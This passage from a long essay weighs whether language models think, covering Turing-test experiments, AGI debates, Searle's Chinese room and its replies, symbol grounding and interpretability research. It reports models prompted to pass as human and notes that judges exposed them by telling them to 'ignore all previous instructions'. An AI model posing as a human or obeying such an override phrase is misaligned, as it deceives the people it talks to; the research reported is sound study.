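To estimate the size of the list, Block starts with 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, a figure from the psychologist George Miller. He supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences:

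number of conversations = (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

He also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of entries then depends only on the possible combinations of the judge's 50 sentences. That leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The impossible size of Block's machine does not affect his main point, which is that intelligence is not just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, because even an imaginary counterexample can refute a definition. The size matters a great deal if passing the test is only supposed to be evidence of intelligence, because we will never meet such a machine. Shieber (2006) argues similarly that a pass can be statistical, rather than logical, proof of intelligence, given weak assumptions about which machines could exist.

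Philosophers also disagree about the imaginary case. In a reply titled *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. McDermott denies that it must be unintelligent. If scientists wrote a program that models a human mind, another program could work out its reply to every possible input in advance and store the results in a table, much as engineers speed up software by saving answers instead of recomputing them. McDermott thinks that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program. But one could equally say that all the thinking took place while the table was being filled in, just as a recording of a well-reasoned lecture can play without anyone reasoning at the time.

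A language model is too small to be such a table even for short conversations. A typical five-minute conversation in the experiments described below had eight messages, four of them from the judge. Even if the judge had only a million possible remarks each time, a table would need 10²⁴ entries, and Llama 3.1 405B has only about 4 × 10¹¹ weights. Block granted that if people build a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it exhibits is its own.

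But a general method need not be intelligent. Block also noted that people in long conversations get bored, lose track and reply by free association, so a machine might match them with some stored replies and a "bag of tricks". He was thinking of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. It looks for key words and rephrases the user's sentences. If someone types "You don't agree with me", it can answer "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

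### Language models against people

Programs have seemed to pass Turing's test before. PC Therapist fooled half the judges in a 1991 competition, and Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of them in 2014. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discounts these results because the trials were very small.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran much larger tests. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for at most five minutes, then said which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

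The machines were GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B, the older model GPT-4o, and ELIZA, which was there to check that the judges could spot a weak imitation. The language models all received instructions to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also had a persona to adopt, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen it after trying five prompts on seven models. This is how often the judges picked the machine as the human:

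| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A rate of 50% means judges do no better than chance. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was well above that in both groups. Llama's result is less clear. Its 45% among undergraduates was not significantly below 50%, but it comes from only 108 games. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so the undergraduates may have had some ability to recognise it as a machine.

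To find out whether judges needed more time, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games, each 15 minutes long, with 205 new Prolific participants. OpenAI had since withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead and gave it the same persona as Llama. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. In the shorter games with Prolific participants, judges had picked Llama 65% of the time. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, but they still could not reliably tell Llama from a person.

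Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He was too optimistic about both the date and the memory required. Llama 3.1 405B takes up several thousand times the billion binary digits he allowed. In the combined results, GPT-4.5 and Llama fooled judges at least 30% of the time even without the persona. But 30% is a low bar, which ELIZA missed by only three points among Prolific participants.

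The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it was also a forecast, not a pass mark. In Turing's original game, the machine has to fool the judge as often as the man does. The man has to lie while the woman can tell the truth, so he might well succeed less than half the time. The 50% that Jones and Bergen require is therefore probably at least as demanding as Turing's standard, and GPT-4.5 exceeded it comfortably.

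### What the judges were judging

Judges picked GPT-4o and ELIZA as the human about equally often, which is hard to explain if the test measures intelligence. GPT-4o can write a program or explain a proof, while ELIZA mostly rearranges the user's words. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Instructions to adopt the persona of a shy young person also doubled GPT-4.5's score, though they can hardly have doubled its ability to think.

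Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's oral examination did, in only 12%. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models have trained on so much writing about them. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable signs that it was a person.

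Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. When Turing wrote, a judge could hope to expose a machine with questions about chess, but now a machine is more likely to be exposed by showing too much knowledge. More precisely, they add, the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, which would explain how GPT-4.5 could outdo real people at seeming human.

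Someone who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time, so the model was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that if two people played against each other, one might also regularly come across as more human.

They also deny that simple tricks could explain the passes, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person, not just plausible. This is only partly convincing, because if judges go by slang and typos, a machine that uses them skilfully can beat a person who does not. In UC San Diego's news release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen himself says the models may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". People had to choose the persona for them.

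The experiments show that language models can behave outwardly as people do in brief chats with strangers. They are weak evidence of inference, because few judges asked questions that required it. Jones and Bergen propose tests that last for hours and use expert judges. A pass would be much better evidence of inference if the experts also asked about unfamiliar material and followed up on the answers.

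### Do current models have general intelligence?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, two computer and data scientists, a linguist and a philosopher argue that current language models have general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They rely on the models' small talk and on their success at difficult tasks, which is better evidence. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson, who describes their argument for the University of California, explains that they look for breadth across subjects and strong performance within each. They do not require perfection or a humanlike mind, and they point out that no individual person can do everything.

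They distinguish three levels of evidence:

- conversation good enough for a Turing test;
- expert performance, such as winning gold at an academic olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields;
- revolutionary discoveries of a kind that few people ever make.

In February 2026 they judged that the leading models had reached the conversational and expert levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

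Like Turing, they argue that we should judge machines by the same standard as people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their remark that we do not "peer inside their heads" to check that other people understand. They answer most objections with a comparison. Models confidently state falsehoods, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio. Although models need far more examples than children do, a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

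These comparisons help show that machines could be intelligent, but not that they are intelligent in the way people are. The two chess masters may have learned very differently and may also choose their moves differently.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus soon replied, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they have never seen, but this does not show that they can reason flexibly. When researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources, the ratings often matched. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less certain, while the models stayed confident.

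This suggests the models did not judge as people do, but they may still have been judging in some other way. Block also thinks inner processes matter, but he says it would be chauvinist to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. The models' overconfidence also showed in their answers, so a good examiner could have found it by asking questions.

Marcus and his co-authors were also unimpressed by AI proofs of open mathematical problems, partly because some problems stay open from neglect rather than difficulty. Neglect would not explain why a famous problem stayed open after many mathematicians had tried to solve it.

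Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that people and machines are not comparable in the way Chen and colleagues suppose. He thinks intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do, whereas we can explain what language models do by the fact that engineers built them to predict tokens. This comes close to the redescription fallacy, since a system might predict tokens and also reason. It also seems to imply, oddly, that we would lose our reason for thinking that people are intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how the brain produces speech.

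The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful objection in a comment on Daily Nous. At a grocer's, he says, a glance is enough to tell that something is a piece of fruit, unless you know that many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit. Similarly, humanlike conversation is good evidence of intelligence in a person, but much weaker evidence in a machine trained to produce it.

Maudlin's point applies better to some behaviours than to others. A wax apple can look like a real one, but it will not taste like one or grow into a tree. Similarly, training on human text more easily explains why a model sounds thoughtful than why it correctly solves an unfamiliar problem.

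Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" covers. The blog post *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that models have it in one sense and lack it in another. In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the same unevenness in mathematics that Tenenbaum reports, and adds that models may answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. Such failures are evidence that models do not think as people do. The trouble with rewording also suggests that some of their correct answers depend on familiar phrasing rather than inference.

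But inference does not require general intelligence. Buckner's lioness makes inferences about giraffes but could do very few of the tasks that people can. So Chen and colleagues could be wrong about general intelligence even if language models think.

### Talk of thinking machines

Turing also predicted that, by the end of the century, people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This has partly come true in everyday speech. Chatbots display the word "Thinking" while a model generates its reasoning trace, and few users object. But people who seriously claim that machines think can still expect to be contradicted, as the replies to Chen and colleagues show.

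Surveys more often ask whether machines are conscious or sentient. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds of 300 American adults attributed at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, only about one in five American adults said that any existing AI was sentient. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because Colombatto and Fleming used a 100-point scale and counted any answer above the lowest point as attributing some experience. Neither figure measures how many people would say that machines think, since someone could say so and still deny that machines feel anything.

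Many people also misunderstand how chatbots work. In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of adults said a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses. In effect, they take it for something like Blockhead. If that is why they deny that it thinks, their answer is evidence only of how they believe it works.

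## Does Searle's Chinese room apply to a machine that learns?

Searle meant his Chinese room argument to cover every program, however it works, and not only machines like Blockhead that just look up their replies. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) took as his example the programs of Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the program should answer no, although the answer isn't in the story. It does this using a script, a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI".

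Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by their shapes. A third batch comes with rules for which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and to the people outside, his answers in both languages seem equally good. But he understands only the English ones. A computer that follows the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it does not understand Chinese either.

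Searle wrote, "Nothing that follows depends upon the details of Schank's programs." The rule book in his room could not be just a list of answers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker could ask for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers, so the book needs a general method of adding. But a pocket calculator has a general method too, so this doesn't show that anything in the room understands numbers.

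### The argument in steps

In 1990, Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They manipulate symbols by rules that ignore what the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

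The thought experiment is meant to support premise 3. Searle concludes only that running a program could not be enough for thinking, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. He thinks that some machines do think, because brains are machines, and he allows that something made of silicon might think if it had the brain's power to cause mental states.

So even if the argument is sound, it does not prove that a computer running a language model doesn't think. For that, we would also need to know which powers of the brain matter and that the computer lacks them. In *Could a Machine Think?*, a reply to Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland remark that an artificial mind would not need the brain's power to smell bad when it rots. They say it is a question for research which powers it would need.

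The Churchlands also argue that premise 3 assumes most of what Searle wants to prove. In 1864, James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have waved a magnet about in a dark room, seen no light, and concluded that electromagnetism cannot be enough to produce light. He would have been wrong, because his hand moved about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to make visible waves. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they deny that its apparent lack of understanding shows what symbol manipulation could achieve in other conditions.

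Searle answers that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas 0s and 1s as such have none. He adds that he could treat the Chinese symbols in the room as chess moves while someone at the window treated them as stock-market predictions, and nothing in the symbols themselves would make either interpretation wrong.

A running program is a physical process, with effects of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the philosopher David Chalmers's parody of Searle's argument: recipes are only symbols, symbols are not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The parody is not quite fair, because a recipe calls for flour and butter, while a program can run on almost anything, including beer cans in one of Searle's examples. But it does show that we cannot tell what a machine gains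 by running a program just from the fact that programs are formal. Philosophers still disagree about whether organising a machine in the right way could give its states content, whatever the machine is made of.

### Who would have to understand Chinese?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He would still not understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system would not either.

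The philosopher Jack Copeland thinks both versions of the argument fail. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, he calls the first invalid because it infers what the system cannot do from what the man cannot do. A company may sell pyjamas to Korea even if Bill, who cleans its offices, has never sold any.

The second version of the argument is valid, but it assumes that if a person cannot do something, no part of him can do it either. As a counterexample, Copeland imagines researchers kidnapping a man and imprinting a program on a small area of his brain. The program proves theorems in tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and future. The man watches the theorems appear on a screen but cannot understand them, so part of him can prove theorems that he cannot.

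Searle might say that understanding is an exception to this, but he would need an argument for that. Copeland claims only that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether the system understands it. He does not claim that the system does, and he thinks Schank's program understood nothing.

Searle also objects that the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand things, since we can describe digestion as information processing. But defenders of the reply need not credit every information processor with understanding, and a stomach, unlike the room, cannot answer questions. Searle's better objection is that the system, like the man, has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings. This may be true, but it restates premise 3, which the thought experiment was supposed to support.

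According to the virtual mind reply, running the program might create a mind that understands Chinese and is separate from both the man and the whole system, somewhat as a games console can run two characters with different abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument for this view from the philosopher David Cole. If someone asks in Chinese what the room had for breakfast, the answer will not describe Searle's breakfast. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories, and deny knowing any Chinese. If these answers came from two minds, neither could be the man's, and the two minds could not both be identical with the one system that produced the answers.

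This shows that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it need not be the man, but it doesn't show that anyone does. A novelist can write two characters who had different breakfasts without creating two minds. Similarly, a chatbot's persona, such as the shy young person GPT-4.5 passed as, can have a different life story from the engineers and the computer without having a mind of its own.

### Searle's Chinese gym

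Schank's team wrote its program by hand. By 1990, many researchers were working with neural networks, which acquire their abilities by adjusting weights. Churchland and Churchland argued that the Chinese room does not apply to such networks because, although a network may learn to manipulate symbols by rules, it basically works by turning one list of numbers into another.

Searle gave two answers. He first argued that a machine taking one step at a time can carry out any computation a network can, so the man in the room could do it too. He then imagined a Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English and act as the units and connections of a network.

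Copeland describes how the gym might work. Players pass each other green tokens to encourage activity and red tokens to discourage it. Each player has a list of how many tokens to give to whom, and these numbers are the network's weights. Suppose one player becomes active only when she has at least three more green tokens than red ones. Two neighbours give her 1 and 3 green tokens, and another gives her 2 red ones. The difference is 2, so she does nothing. If she should have been active, the trainer shouts to her neighbours to change their lists. Next time they give her 2 and 4 green tokens and 1 red one. The difference is now 5, so she becomes active.

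After enough training, the gym might learn to answer Chinese questions well, though no player had learned any Chinese. But Searle denies that the gym as a whole could learn what the words mean. His only arguments for this are premise 3 and the players' ignorance. Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron understands English either, although the whole brain does.

They also point out that a gym is far too small. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. Simulating it with one person for each connection would take at least 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the world's population. Simulating the language model Llama 3.1 405B with one person for each weight would take fewer, but still about 50 times the world's population. Few of us can have reliable intuitions about what such a large crowd could do.

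Copeland finds two faulty steps in the gym argument. The first infers that the gym doesn't understand Chinese because the players don't, which is the same mistake as in the example of Bill and the pyjamas. The second infers that the network doesn't understand Chinese because the gym simulating it doesn't. Searle himself warns that a simulation may lack the powers of the real thing, as a simulated storm does. By the same reasoning, a network might understand Chinese even if a rough simulation of it in a gym did not.

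Copeland's first objection also applies to language models, but the second mostly does not. A language model already runs as a program on ordinary computers. Someone who did the same calculations on paper would be running the model very slowly, not simulating it.

In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) argues that defenders of thinking networks have three options. If they define a network by its computations, he says, the Chinese room argument applies to it. If they define it by its formal pattern, whatever it is made of, the Chinese gym argument applies. If they define it by physical features such as voltages, then in his view they have stopped talking about computation and are speculating about neurobiology. He imagines a gym that simulates the effect of cocaine on the brain, in which messenger boys play the molecules of a neurotransmitter and wicked witches keep them away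 from their desks. He says nobody would believe that the gym feels high.

The example of the simulated storm is persuasive about feelings, but inference may not require feelings. Simulating some things produces the real thing. A program that simulates a pocket calculator, for instance, gives sums as correct as the calculator's. Searle would answer that neither the program nor the calculator knows that "4" means four, so the calculator example does not refute him. But it does show that we need a reason to think understanding is like a storm, which a simulation does not produce, rather than like a sum, which it does.

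A thought experiment by Zenon Pylyshyn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a difficulty for Searle's position. Suppose that surgeons gradually replaced your brain cells with chips that passed on exactly the same signals. You would go on talking just as before. If Searle is right, you might at some point stop meaning anything by what you said, although nobody listening could tell. Searle can accept this, but he would then have to explain what the chips had failed to preserve.

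### One step of a language model by hand

A modern version of the room needs a different book, one filled with weights. Suppose that a woman who knows no Chinese has this enormous book, a chart that gives every Chinese token a number, and a short set of instructions in English for doing arithmetic. The people outside have asked her, in Chinese, for her favourite colour. She has already handed back the tokens for "My favourite is" and is now working out the next one.

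Her calculations have taken her through every layer of the network except the last step. In a real model, she would now have a list of thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two, 2 and −1. The book gives two weights for each token. She multiplies each number on her list by the matching weight and adds the results, which gives the token's score:

score of token 17 = (2 × 0.9) + (−1 × 0.2) = 1.6

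She does the same for the other tokens and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way. With a vocabulary of three tokens, she gets:

| Token | Weights in the book | Score | Probability | Meaning, which she does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.9, 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.59 | blue |
| 52 | 0.5, −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.36 | green |
| 80 | −0.3, 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.05 | soup |

She picks a token at random according to these probabilities, gets 17, and copies the character from her chart. The people outside read that her favourite colour is blue. She does not know that she has named a colour, or even that anyone asked her a question.

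A full-sized model would take her much longer. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so at one operation a second, without sleep, she would need about 26,000 years to produce one token. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Daniel Dennett thought speed was essential to intelligence, because a creature that works out too late what is happening around it cannot look after itself. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right about understanding. If aliens thought a thousand times faster than we do, that would not mean we understand nothing.

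This case doesn't refute any of Searle's three premises. The woman's arithmetic is as formal as the original rules, since she does it without regard to what the numbers stand for. Minds still have contents. Premise 3 covers all formal procedures, whether an author wrote the weights or training produced them. She could carry out the training by hand, replacing each weight with a better one, and she would still learn no Chinese. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) applies the Chinese room to neural networks, with learned weights in place of explicit rules.

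The Chinese room argument does not support the claim that unthinking learning could never produce thought, because it applies equally to a program that a thoughtful person wrote line by line.

The case does weaken the intuition that any understanding in the answers must belong to the programmers. Searle wrote that any meaning a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. This is plausible for Schank's program, whose programmers knew about restaurants and wrote down what they knew. But the engineers who wrote the woman's instructions may know no Chinese. They did not choose the weights and cannot tell what each one does just by looking at it. A sceptic can still say that the understanding belongs to the people who wrote the training text, but must then explain how the model gives apt answers to questions none of them considered.

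The woman's testimony that she doesn't understand Chinese is also no evidence about whether the calculations amount to understanding it. She sees only one multiplication after another, so we would expect her to say the same thing either way.

### Are the learned weights still a rule book?

Some recent writers think that learning undermines the argument more seriously. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* calls the argument "dead" in its classic form, because a model in training builds a map of meanings that nobody programmed. The article illustrates this by rating animals on two scales, deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake closer to the scorpion (about 3.2 units) than to the tiger (about 7.3). Real models use thousands of such scales, and words with similar meanings tend to end up close together.

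This is a real difference from a book that matches isolated squiggles. But we labelled the scales "deadly" and "fast". Without the labels, the map shows only how the words relate to one another, and Searle would say that the coordinates are just more symbols. Schank's scripts also related symbols to one another, but a programmer supplied those relations, whereas the model found them in evidence about how people use words.

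Kim (2026) argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the room is persuasive because we imagine a man turning the pages of a fixed rule book that someone else wrote. That was a fair picture of AI in 1980, but it does not fit systems that form their own internal structure. Kim accepts that Searle's formal argument may survive, but he thinks anyone who applies it to language models should defend it without this image.

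Kim also divides understanding into three parts: capturing the structure of the world, having access to one's own internal states, and having experiences. The division is useful because a system could have one part without the others. Kim describes the Chinese room as having a lot of experience and almost none of the other two, but the experience belongs to the man inside. We cannot credit the room with his experience any more than we can credit the company with Bill's cleaning.

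Theories that use history to explain why a frog's brain state is about flies can also apply to learning. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that natural selection and learning are both crucial to giving states genuine content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, the states of most machines are like counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. But a machine with the right history of learning could apparently have states with genuine content. On this view, a trained network might have such states even though an exact copy that came about by accident would not.

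*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) applies a similar idea to a pair of artificial agents. When an experimenter fixed what their signals meant, the agents resembled the man in the Chinese room. When the agents developed their own signals through rewards for success, the signals got their significance from what they had helped the agents do, which gave them a function that does not depend on an outside interpreter. Searle and Dretske disagree about whether a function is enough for meaning, so the experiment cannot settle their dispute. Language models also learn most of their words from text written by people, not by using the words successfully themselves.

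### How could symbols get their meaning?

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols could come to mean anything to the system that uses them. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in Chinese, so that each definition leads only to more characters. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, his answer is that some symbols must connect to something outside language, such as what the system perceives or does. Not every word needs its own connection. In Harnad's example, someone who already knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from a description.

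This suggests another answer to Searle, the robot reply. If the computer were inside a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols could become linked to the things they stand for. Searle says that anyone who gives this reply concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He also denies that the robot would understand anything. He imagines himself inside it, receiving some symbols that come from the camera and handing back some that move the arms. He doesn't know that the symbols do either of these things, so they still mean nothing to him.

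Searle's first point is right, but his second again relies on the ignorance of someone inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also objected in 1980 that a robot whose camera connects to its arms through a baffled man may have the wrong kind of connection to the world, but it doesn't follow that every connection would be wrong.

Harnad accepts the Chinese room argument against pure symbol manipulation and thinks research should turn to robots instead. In their 1993 exchange, Searle told him that if "grounding" just means having content, the word adds nothing, and if it means something else, it is irrelevant. Harnad admitted he could not guarantee that even a fully grounded robot would mean anything by its symbols. He thought only conscious thoughts have meaning in the full sense. So for Harnad, grounding may be necessary for meaning but not enough.

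Grounding might at least rule out rival interpretations of a system's symbols. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) argues that current models face an "ambiguity barrier" that prevents them from tying words to definite concepts. This resembles Searle's point that the same symbols could stand for chess moves. But people who had seen apples wrote "apple" in the training text, and nobody used the word for a chess move. If this history can fix what a word refers to, the model's word "apple" can refer to apples without the model having seen one. Even then, the model's sentences may not mean anything, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for instance, say that they do not.

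### Could something think without senses?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) examines the argument that language models do not really think because they have no senses and real thought requires senses. He replies that whether language models lack senses depends on whether text input counts as a sense, and that real thought does not require senses.

He asks us to imagine a pure thinker, a being that has never been able to sense anything and cannot form images. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A much earlier, related idea is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. Created all at once in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, he would still affirm that he exists. But the floating man has senses and merely cannot use them, so he is not quite a pure thinker.

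Chalmers knows of no human example of a pure thinker, and he thinks that a person born without any senses would probably never develop thought. But he argues that we can conceive of a pure thinker without contradiction, so we should accept that one is possible unless we find a reason why it isn't. The best candidate is the theory that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".

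A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and its own thoughts, and could suppose that something outside it causes those thoughts. But it could not fully grasp what red, pain or dancing is. If it could also exchange text with people, it could think about much more. Most of us have never met Barack Obama, but we can think about him because we have read or heard about him. Chalmers argues that a pure thinker with language could do the same, because its use of the name would trace back through other speakers to Obama.

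Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses does not prevent language models from thinking. His argument is weaker against Searle than against Harnad. Chalmers suggests that concepts such as "and" or "two" get their content largely from the role they play in thinking, but Searle would say that a role in a formal system is still only form. Imagining a being that already thinks also does not show whether a program could give it thoughts.

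### What cameras and robot bodies add

Many current models also train on images. Someone can point a phone at an apple and ask a chatbot what it is, and Nonzero takes the correct answer to show that the chatbot connects the word to the thing. The image does link apples to the word "apple" without relying on anyone's description, which answers the complaint that a model has only words to go on.

Training a network on images does not answer Searle, because the images reach it as numbers. Chalmers notes that models process text and images in much the same way, so it is puzzling why images should give them sensory concepts if text does not. Images also seem to improve other abilities surprisingly little. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image training, the two versions got similar results on exams such as those for law school. Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues found that models trained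 only on text arrange colours in nearly the same pattern as models that have also seen images. This suggests that text contains much of the structure of colour, but not that either kind of model knows what red looks like.

A robot body lets a machine act and make mistakes that text cannot correct. A model that has only read about cups may describe perfectly how to pick one up, but if a robot closes its hand too early, the cup stays on the table. Stanford Law School's *Can Machines Think?* asks whether the room would still only manipulate symbols if it had memory, feedback and the ability to connect symbols to action. It points out that people also learn language gradually, through exposure and correction.

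The philosopher Tim Crane argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if Searle memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese speakers, he would before long work out what the symbols meant. That is surely true, but Searle already has a mind and another language to help him. A robot would have only its program, its body and what it had learned, and Searle's premise 3 does not cover what those could achieve together.

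## What has been found inside trained language models?

The people outside Searle's room could judge it only by its answers, but researchers with access to a language model can also examine the calculations that produced an answer. This matters because a model can reach the same answer in very different ways. It might complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" because that sentence was in its training data. It might use a learned shortcut, since "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". Or it might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, which is the only one of the three that looks like inference.

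### Reading a network's activity and changing it

Some experiments try to read information from a network's activity, the numbers it computes for each token at every layer. Millière and Buckner give the example of whether a model represents a sentence's subject as singular or plural. Researchers record the activity for many sentences and train a simple program, called a probe, to sort the recordings into singular and plural. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activity contains that information.

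The network may still make no use of it. You can roughly tell how fast a car is going from the noise of its engine, but muffling the noise would not slow the car down. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens to the output. One way is to add a direction to it:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, which average (4, 1) for plural subjects and (1, 2) for singular ones. The direction from singular to plural is the difference, (3, −1). If a sentence with a singular subject produces the activity (1, 3), adding the direction at a strength of 1 gives (4, 2). If the model now writes "are" instead of "is", it was probably using this information to choose the verb.

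Millière and Buckner suggest that when a model gets a verb wrong by itself, researchers can check whether the probe also reads the wrong grammatical number from the model's activity. If correcting that activity corrects the verb, the model had probably represented the subject's number incorrectly.

### A board inside a network trained on moves

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods on a small network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a grid and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap in a line. The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction was a legal move more than 99.9% of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because another network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening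 moves, did almost as well on games with that opening.

Li and colleagues' probes identified whether each square was empty, black or white from the trained network's activity, with an error rate below 2%. On an untrained network, the probes were wrong about a quarter of the time. The researchers then changed the trained network's activity so that the probes classified a disc as the other colour. The network's predictions switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board.

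This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict symbols can learn to represent the situation the symbols describe. It counts against one reason for accepting premise 2 of the argument about language models, which is that such training could produce only links between words. But representing a board is not yet thinking, which even in the broad sense requires moving from one content to another. A sceptic can also point out that Othello is a very simple game in which every legal move depends on the board, whereas a model can predict a lot of ordinary text without keeping track of what it describes.

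### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such movements in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their company, Anthropic, released in 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model's calculation using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their explanations by changing the activity of the original model.

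For the sentence about Dallas, the researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and together with the Texas features these led to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital instead made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

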